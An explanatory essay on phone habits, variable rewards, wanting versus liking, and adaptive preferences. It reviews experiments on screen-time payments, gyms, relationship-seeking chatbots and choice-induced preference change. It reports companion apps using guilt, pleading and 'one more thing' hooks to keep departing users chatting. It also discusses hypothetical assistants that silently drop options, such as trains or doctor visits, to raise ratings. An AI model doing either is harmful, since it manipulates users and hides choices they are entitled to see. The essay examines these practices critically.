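Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, adapted this model to smartphones and estimated it from an experiment. In their version, a person's stock of past use changes from one three-week period to the next like this:

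next stock = *ρ* × (current stock + current use)

They estimated *ρ* at about 0.3 and found that each extra unit of stock raises use by about 1.15 units. Suppose a new feature leads someone to spend 30 extra minutes a day on an app for three weeks, and the company then removes it. The person enters the next period with 0.3 × 30 = 9 extra units of stock, so daily use stays about 10 minutes higher. Those 10 minutes feed the stock too, which becomes 0.3 × (9 + 10), or a little under 6, and use in the following period is nearly 7 minutes higher. After that the extra use shrinks by about a third every three weeks. (Allcott and colleagues quote a smaller carry-over for the second period, equivalent to about 3 minutes here, but that figure leaves out the stock added by the extra use in the first.)

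### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment from March to July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the analysis focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

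A random quarter of them could earn a bonus during one three-week period, and learned about it three weeks before it began. They received $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. Separately, a random 60 percent got a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Most could get more time after reaching a limit, often only after a wait, but some could not.

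The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it was available. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, about a third of the original effect. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes, or about a fifth.

People's forecasts of how long the effect would last were close to the truth, but they hardly acted on them. If they had been as forward-looking as Becker and Murphy's consumers, they would have cut back before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. They did cut back, but only by about 12 percent of what the model predicts for such people. It seems people can know that today's use will increase tomorrow's and still ignore this when they pick up the phone.

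The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Setting limits was optional, yet 78 percent of the people with the tool still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. But about half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone, which did not happen with the bonus.

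Allcott and colleagues take the limits as evidence of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. They priced the temptation by comparing the two treatments. A charge of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so the 24 minutes that the limits saved at first correspond to about $1.09 an hour. In the model, removing the temptation first saves those 24 minutes, and the lower use then weakens the habit, which saves about as much again. The total is 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) round to a third in a policy brief.

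The 31 percent depends on the model, unlike the 16 percent, which was measured. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as the habit built up by past use weakened, but it shrank slightly. Perhaps people became less motivated to keep to the limits, or habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Still, most of the alternative assumptions Allcott and colleagues tried gave a share larger than 31 percent. The effect also varies widely between people. They estimate that removing temptation would save less than 10 minutes a day for a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for about an eighth.

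The participants had chosen to take part, and the experiment began early in the pandemic, when most people were using their phones more than usual. It tested only reductions in use. The model treats increases and reductions alike, but a feed that increased use for three weeks might have a larger or smaller lasting effect than a payment that reduced it.

### The man who wishes he didn't

Suppose a man opens a video app every time he sits down on the train, and wishes he didn't. Does he prefer watching videos to looking out of the window?

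He may have a habit in the psychologists' sense, so that sitting in the seat triggers him to open the videos whatever he thinks of them. He may instead have acquired a taste, as in the economists' model, so that watching is worth more to him now that he has got to know the people in the videos, even if he regrets the change. Or he may be giving in to temptation, because he wants the videos when the phone is in his hand but not when he thinks about it the night before.

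Two tests would help tell a habit from a preference. One is to make the videos dull for a few days. The other is to offer him, the night before, a lock that keeps the app closed during the journey.

| Why he opens the app | Opens it when the videos are dull? | Accepts the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Yes, at least for a while | Yes |
| Acquired taste | Less often | No |
| Temptation | Less often | Yes |

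If he has only a habit, he does not prefer the videos, because he would rank the window first whenever asked and would choose the lock if he could. The habit would count as a preference only under a broad definition like Franklin and colleagues'. But an acquired taste is a real change in preference. Temptation is harder to classify, because his ranking depends on when he makes it.

His wish to stop doesn't tell us which of these applies. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that about 70 percent of smokers say they want to quit but fewer than one in ten succeed each year, and that habits get much of the blame. But smokers also crave cigarettes, and a craving is a strong want, not an automatic response.

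The results in *Digital Addiction* suggest that real phone use has a mixture of causes. Use fell by more than a third when an hour on the apps cost $2.50, so much of it responded to its consequences, unlike a strict habit. The popularity of the limits points to temptation, and the lasting effect of the bonus would fit an acquired taste. Allcott and colleagues say the lasting effect could also come from learning, from friendships that fade without attention, or from cues and automatic responses. A habit may explain why the man opens the app without explaining why he stays for half an hour.

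A system that counts openings would treat all three cases alike, so it would overestimate how much the man wants the videos if he is acting from habit. The habit may soon lead to a preference, because each automatic opening exposes him to more videos, which he may come to like.

### When the context changes or the payments stop

If contexts trigger habits, changing the context should weaken them. This is the habit discontinuity hypothesis, which predicts that attempts to change a habit will work best just after a life change, such as moving house. Buyalskaya and colleagues consider it an open question whether such changes work by removing cues or by altering prices and opportunities. The popcorn experiments support the first explanation, because even the hand people ate with mattered. They kept eating stale popcorn when they used their dominant hand, which suggests that using the other hand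 made them pay attention.

People carry their phones with them, so moving house may disrupt an app habit less than a gym habit. Notifications can also cue the habit anywhere. The man on the train might do better to move the app off his home screen than to change his route.

Breaking a habit doesn't guarantee that the behaviour ends, either. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, argues that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting behaviour change. People can keep doing something because they value it, without it ever becoming automatic, and they can choose to resume a behaviour after the habit has gone.

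In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid university students to go to the gym eight times in a month. Attendance stayed higher after the payments stopped, mostly among students who had not been regulars before. Charness and Gneezy suggested that enough paid visits could move some people past a threshold for forming a habit. Acland and Levy ran a similar experiment in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2013). They also found an increase that outlasted the payments, but much of it disappeared over the winter vacation, as one would expect if habits depend on a stable routine.

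Larger trials have been more discouraging. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported testing 54 four-week programmes, most with small rewards, on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half raised attendance while they ran, but only 8 percent had a measurable effect afterwards. The programmes may have been too short, since gym habits took about six months to form in Buyalskaya and colleagues' data.

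## Can unpredictable rewards make people want what they do not enjoy?

Once the man on the train has opened his video app, he keeps swiping. Most of the videos bore him, a few delight him, and he can't tell which kind is coming next. According to a popular account, this uncertainty keeps him swiping as it keeps a gambler at a slot machine, and he can end up craving videos he hardly enjoys. That account is true only if unpredictable rewards increase wanting and wanting can grow without liking.

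### Four ways to reward a pigeon

The psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner worked out how the timing of rewards affects behaviour in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), mostly by feeding pigeons for pecking at a disc. A schedule is the rule that determines which pecks earn food.

| Schedule | When food arrives (example) | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every 20th peck | Fast bursts, with a pause after each reward |
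| Variable ratio | After 20 pecks on average, but sometimes 3 and sometimes 50 | Fast and steady, with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | For the first peck after each full minute | Slow after a reward, then faster as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | For the first peck after an unpredictable wait | Steady but slower |

A variable-ratio schedule encourages fast, steady responding. Food depends on the number of pecks, so pecking faster brings it sooner. And because the next peck might always bring food, the pigeon has no reason to rest after a reward.

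Animals on this schedule also keep responding for longer after the rewards stop. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a paper on teaching methods for autism, describes two established explanations. One is that the animal has learned to keep responding while frustrated. The other is that it has learned that a run of failures usually ends in a reward, so it keeps responding through a new one. An animal that has earned food with every response has learned neither of these things.

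But making rewards rarer can also make animals work more slowly. In *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (2018), rats with a one-in-ten chance of food on each response worked faster than rats with a one-in-twenty chance. An app would presumably lose people if its good videos were too rare, even if they appeared unpredictably.

### Learning from surprise

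Psychologists and computer scientists often describe learning from rewards with one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when a reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The expected reward is the old estimate. Suppose the man on the train expects a video to give him 5 points of enjoyment, his learning rate is 0.2, and the next four videos give him 10, 0, 0 and 10.

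| Video | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 10 | +5.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0 | −6.00 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 0 | −4.80 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 10 | +6.16 | 5.07 |

If every video were worth exactly 5 points, he would never be surprised and his estimate would stay at 5. The mixed feed keeps surprising him, yet after four videos his estimate is almost back where it began. So the rule explains why an unpredictable feed stays surprising, but not why he would value it more than a steady feed with the same average.

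The rule doesn't explain persistence either. If both feeds became worthless, his estimate of each would fall by a fifth with every video. The slot-machine account works only if uncertainty has some further effect, such as strengthening wanting directly.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence that changed many minds, including their own.

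Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it.

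Rats can come to want something unpleasant. In one experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mild shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks because it is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It is an urge set off by cues such as the sight of a drug or a vivid thought of it, and it can operate without conscious desire. A person can feel the urge while sincerely wishing to quit.

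The evidence in people is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Suppressing dopamine lowers how much people say they want rewards, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Up to 45 percent of patients on some drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This last result fits the theory, which requires only that wanting outgrow liking, not that liking fall.

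Rats are more strongly drawn to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. Uncertain rewards also make rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier doses of a drug can. Robinson and Berridge cite a link between problem gambling and a larger dopamine response to amphetamine, but this does not show that uncertain rewards caused the difference. Researchers have shown that uncertainty can strengthen wanting in rats. They have also shown that wanting can separate from liking in people, mostly in studies of drugs and medicines, but they have not shown that unpredictable rewards cause this separation.

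### Is a feed a slot machine?

*Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) reports that Jonathan Badeen, a cofounder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that behaviourist research inspired its algorithms. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) cautions that there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use a variable-ratio schedule. The rewards are variable and intermittent, but that is a weaker claim.

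The comparison also fits some features better than others. Swiping through videos resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since each swipe might bring a good one, and swiping faster brings it sooner. Checking for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because likes arrive whether or not anyone checks. In the laboratory, variable-interval schedules produce slower responding than variable-ratio schedules.

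*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn from likes. The study covered over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. Its model extends the rule above by having each person keep a running estimate of how fast likes come in. When the estimate rises, waiting to post means missing more likes, so the person should post sooner. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated rate was high than when it was low. On the forums it was 8 to 18 percent shorter. The learning model fit about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than a model with no learning did.

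These data cannot rule out other explanations. For example, someone on holiday may post more often and with better pictures. So Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that supposedly came from other users. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce.

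The experiment changed how many likes people got on average, but the spread was the same in both halves, so it did not test unpredictability. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) likewise compared high and low numbers of likes. No published experiment appears to have varied unpredictability in a real feed. Such an experiment would show two groups equally good videos, at even intervals for one group and random intervals for the other, and compare how long people watched, how much they enjoyed it and how much they wanted to return.

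More recent work also gives reward learning a smaller role. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posting histories of 2,696 Twitter users. The best ones combined learning from likes with a habit component, which repeats the person's recent pace of posting, and they fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. When a post got more likes than usual, the next one tended to come sooner, but the effect was small. The most frequent posters relied more on habit than others did. They seem to have kept posting partly regardless of rewards, whereas on the slot-machine account heavy users should be chasing them. Both papers studied posting, though, and most people spend far more time scrolling than posting.

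### Companions that people like less and miss more

The best evidence that a digital product can separate wanting from liking comes from chatbots, though unpredictable rewards play no obvious part in it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user's life, and randomly assigned each person to one of five levels, from cold and formal to very warm. They set the level with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity to strengthen these traits or subtracted to weaken them.

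At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. Engagement with the relationship-seeking versions fell by only about 3 points, and slightly more than half of the narrowing happened because people found the cold versions more engaging over time.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week people rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a measure of attachment. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. At the end, people who had used those versions were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they had been at the start. A separate group that talked to the chatbot only once showed no such effect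 a month later.

Kirk and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so that last difference is good evidence that the chatbots shifted people's preferences, at least their reported ones. It is less clear that this shift is "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense, because sadness at a parting is different from an urge that a cue sets off. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it happened with the cold versions too. In a more behavioural test, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 percent did, with no reliable average difference between the warm and cold versions.

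The average also combines different patterns. Liking and wanting rose together for 45 percent of people, but for 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters.

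Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at the model's second-warmest setting, and the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than that peak, but models had been getting warmer since 2023.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection or emotional health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A rough comparison with the group that talked only once suggests that this gap reflects a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing personal matters. The last measurements came at the end of the month, so nobody knows how long the extra demand for companionship lasted.

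Companion apps can also hold people's attention without changing their preferences. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats with six popular apps, ending each chat by saying goodbye. Five of the apps answered with guilt, teasing or pressure to stay in 37 percent of chats, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

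They then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Everyone could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
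| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply offered an unknown reward, and people stayed out of curiosity. In a follow-up experiment, this reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. It increased wanting without increasing liking, though the effect lasted only about a minute and a half. The reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

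De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters of them people restated their intention to leave, often politely. A system that counts messages would have scored those goodbyes as engagement. In another experiment, people who read the pleading or coercive replies were more inclined to quit the app, but those who read the "one more thing" reply were not. A company that watched only for complaints might therefore keep the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective tactic.

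### The dispute over "addiction"

*The Struggle for Human Attention* (2020) calls the pursuit of likes an "addiction", and Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. Whether the word fits depends on what happens when people try to stop and how much harm they will accept to continue.

The case for applying the theory here is strongest for a minority of people. Robinson and Berridge first proposed it for drugs, but they now think that some vulnerable people develop the same heightened wanting through gambling, food or pornography. Brain scans of such people show unusually strong reactions to cues associated with these rewards. The Parkinson's patients provide more persuasive evidence, because a change in their dopamine system seems to have produced compulsive behaviour, including internet use, without any drug of abuse.

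Sceptics can reply that people with an addiction are supposed to have lost control, whereas phone users respond to ordinary incentives, as the payments in *Digital Addiction* showed. Some theorists argue that even drug use is a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge answer that a compulsion need not be irresistible at every moment. A starving person may refuse food several times and still give in eventually. On this view, an addicted person can respond to a payment, so phone users' response to payments doesn't show whether they are addicted.

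A better objection is that the word "addiction" covers too much. If half of a population counts as addicted, the term no longer distinguishes people who lose a job or stop sleeping. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling and gaming disorders but no disorder of social media use. Kirk and colleagues think their results fit displacement better than addiction, meaning that the chatbot takes up time people could have spent on something more rewarding. Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and how strongly people's posting followed likes or habit. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive.

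However, a minority may be vulnerable even if the average person is not. Robinson and Berridge report that even with heroin, only 25 to 40 percent of people who try it become addicted. So "addiction" may be the right word for some heavy users but not for most, whose trouble looks more like ordinary temptation.

### More use, less benefit

Ordinary temptation can be enough for a system to raise its score while making people worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a model of a platform whose goal is to help its users but which can observe only how long they stay.

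They split each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one moves on to the next video whenever the current one hooks him. The reflective one decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave when no video has hooked the impulsive one. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective one's preferences as the user's true preferences. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective side while it is still interested.
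- *W* is the value of doing something else for the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive side, which they call "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. The user first watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once he has had enough, he watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on impulse and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

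videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0, because he stays away | 0 |

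If only moreishness changes, raising it increases engagement and reduces the user's benefit until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement in this case always peaks at the level where the user gets no benefit. But if the more moreish videos are also better, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. The platform can't distinguish these cases using viewing time alone.

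In the model, what the user wants stays the same even as engagement rises. He also opens the app only when he expects to benefit, which may not be true of real users. If he opened it out of habit, then at a moreishness of 0.75 he would watch eight videos and end each visit half a point worse off than if he had stayed away.

He could also try to train the feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to users who skip tempting content so that the algorithm will learn to stop offering it. Suppose the music listener wants bossa nova while she works, but pop holds her attention for longer. If the app aims for listening time and enough other users prefer pop, it will play her pop by default. Skipping the pop costs her some enjoyment now in return for more bossa nova later. It is worth it only if she looks far enough ahead:

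her horizon > *B*/(*B* − *P*)

Here *B* is how much she values a bossa nova session and *P* is how much she values a pop session. If *B* is 10 and *P* is 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If *P* is 9, she has to look more than 10 ahead, because the gain from each improved recommendation is smaller. If she is less patient than that, she plays whatever the app offers.

A button that signals "not this" can help, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose pop keeps the listener engaged for twice as long as bossa nova and pressing the button takes away 1 point. In the first example, the horizon she needs then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. But Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly interprets their strategies. The listener would have to know that she prefers bossa nova for work, and the app would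 have to identify why she keeps skipping songs she likes.

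## Do people come to want what they can get?

A listener who is too impatient to train her app plays whatever it offers. After a year, she may sincerely say that it plays what she likes. The app may have learned her taste, or she may have come to like what it plays. In the second case, philosophers would call her taste an adaptive preference, one that a person forms or changes in response to the available options.

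### The fox and the grapes

The term became standard through Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, aimed the story at the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them. So, Elster argues in the title chapter, the fox's preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him. And if wants could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy everyone, and this kind of utilitarianism could not be used to choose between policies.

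The fable doesn't quite fit the idea, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in a preface to the 2016 edition. The fox comes to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour. A purer case would be a fox who knows they are sweet but no longer wants them.

### Why she stopped asking for the train

Suppose a woman plans her trips with an AI assistant that used to suggest overnight trains alongside flights. It gradually stops mentioning the trains, perhaps because people who book flights finish sooner and give higher ratings. At first she sometimes wonders about the train, but a year later she no longer does.

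She may have forgotten that the train exists, in which case her ranking of trains and flights hasn't changed. Or she may have learned from flying more often that she sleeps better in a hotel than in a bunk. Her new preference is then based on what the options are like, not on which ones she can get.

She may also have talked herself out of wanting the train. Elster calls this character planning, in which people notice the limits on what they can have and deliberately shape their wants to fit. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like it. The fox doesn't change his wants deliberately. According to Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Elster also says that planners usually learn to value what they can have, while the fox belittles what he can't. Elster adds that sour grapes tends to turn people against the missing option more than they need to.

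Hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or pain over time, changes how a situation feels, but people may still rank their options as before. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people report their mood at random moments over a week, and found no sign that the patients were less happy. Presumably most of the patients still wanted a working kidney. Adaptation is also less complete than its reputation suggests. Richard Lucas (2007), using surveys that followed people for years, found that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and recovered little afterwards. The reputation owes much to a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, in which 22 lottery winners were not reliably happier than other people from the same area.

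The explanations differ in what they predict if the assistant starts offering trains again.

| Why she stopped asking | What changed | If the train returns |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot about it | Her attention | She books it |
| She learned that flying suits her | Her knowledge | She keeps flying |
| She decided to stop wanting it | Her preference, on purpose | She may reconsider, and knows why she stopped |
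| Airports no longer bother her | Her feelings about flying | She may well book it |
| She went off trains because she couldn't get them | Her preference, without her noticing | She passes it up, at least at first |

Only the last is an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Either learning or adaptation could lead her to ignore the returning train, so what she does next would not always show which had occurred.

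### Is there anything wrong with settling?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people are doing, and that we should look at what they are able to do and be. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in that society. The survey was about health, not wants, and the widows may have lowered their expectations or just kept quiet, but in either case sending doctors to those who complained would have favored the men.

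Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years while men moved up to better-paid work. She did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were. In response to such cases, Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that she argues a society owes people whether or not they have learned to ask for them.

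But a list like that can make poor women sound like dupes. Serene Khader tries to avoid this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last so that her husband will treat her better may be making a shrewd bargain on bad terms. Khader calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably change it given better conditions and a chance to think it over. This lets her criticize the terms the woman faced without faulting the woman's reasoning.

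Colburn thinks the problem with an adaptive preference is how it formed, whatever its content. It isn't enough that the person is unaware of the process, as Elster had said, because people also get hungry through a process they are unaware of, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. People's approval of their own wants doesn't guarantee that those wants are autonomous either. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a life with few options.

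Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning it could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Anyone who learns what happened must either find another reason to want ice cream or start to treat the desire as an unwanted craving. Likewise, the fox can't go on avoiding the grapes for their sourness once he sees that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach.

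In reply, Donald Bruckner's *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Bruckner also defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. He holds that a preference's origin does not disqualify it, and that what matters is what people make of it when they reflect on it. A pianist who was never going to have a concert career, and who has come to love teaching, has no reason to go back to pining for the stage. La Fontaine seems to have agreed, since he ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain.

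These views differ on the case of the missing train. Sen, Nussbaum and Khader would have little to object to, since people can flourish without sleeping on trains. For Colburn and Bruckner, the verdict would depend on how the traveler responds when someone tells her what the assistant did. If she doesn't mind and gives her own reasons for flying, the influence no longer explains her preference, and she has endorsed it.

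Suppose a health insurer's assistant stops offering appointments with a doctor, and a patient comes to prefer the assistant's advice. Nussbaum and Khader would object even if he were content. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, would ask whether withdrawing the appointments was unjust, because he holds that preferences shaped by injustice are not autonomous. Bruckner's test looks weakest here, because a patient who has spent a year lowering his expectations of medical care will rely on those lowered expectations when he reflects.

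In one way, the assistant's users are also worse off than the fox, who knew the grapes were there. They don't know that an option is gone, so they can't complain about it or take their business elsewhere. A line saying "trains are also available" would fix most of this problem.

### Liking what you chose

All of this assumes that people adapt their preferences. The longest line of evidence began with Jack Brehm, who in 1956 asked 225 female students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a portable radio. Each student then chose one of two products to keep and rated all eight again. Ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, especially when the student had first rated the two similarly.

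The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. The toaster's good points conflict with the student's having turned it down, so she decides it wasn't very good. Like the fox with the grapes, she thinks less of what she doesn't have, though she gave it up by choice.

For half a century, psychologists repeated this design and kept finding the same shift. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that the shift would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then picks the apple over the banana. If her preferences stay the same and she is next offered the banana or the cherry, how often should she take the banana?

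Suppose a woman rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, chooses the apple over the banana, and is then offered the banana or the cherry. If her equal ratings hide slight differences, we should expect her to take the banana only about a third of the time, even if her preferences haven't changed. There are six ways to rank three fruits, and her first choice leaves three: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of them. In an experiment with four-year-olds, the children took the previously rejected item 37 percent of the time, which the researchers had compared with 50 percent.

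Brehm's design has the same flaw. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gives two products the same rating rarely likes them exactly equally. Her choice shows which one she liked more, and she will tend to rate that one higher the next time.

Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students who ranked 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second. When the choice came between the rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. When it came last, they still moved apart by 1.75 places, even though the choice came too late to affect either ranking. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

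Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, because stable preferences can produce an apparent shift in either direction. They still think psychologists should abandon the original design.

Better designs do find an effect of choosing. One measures it as the difference between Chen and Risen's two groups. Another ensures that the choice cannot reflect what people already preferred. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to read, but the screen had shown nonsense. They then gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not when a computer had chosen for them.

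*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four such results and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the uncorrected literature. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and estimated the effect at 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. Some experiments still find no effect, including the one in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, but choosing something probably makes people like it a little more.

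It is much less clear whether that lasts. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which Sharot's team asked 39 students to rate 80 holiday destinations, choose between similar ones, and rate the destinations again three years later. Izuma and Murayama are not convinced by the long-term result because people made the comparison choices three years after the original ones, when they may have answered more or less carefully. The team also reported no significant difference from the comparison at that point.

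People make choices in feeds all day, so even a small effect from each one could add up. But most of those choices, such as skipping a video, hardly matter to them. Chen and Risen found a hint of a real effect only in a second study, after making the choice more important.

### Talking yourself into it

Dissonance theory also predicts that people who argue for something they oppose will come to support it, if they feel they chose to make the argument. Without outside pressure to explain why they made it, they have to reconcile it with their opinions. Psychologists test this with a design called induced compliance, which for decades produced some of the largest effects in the field. One 1983 experiment found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

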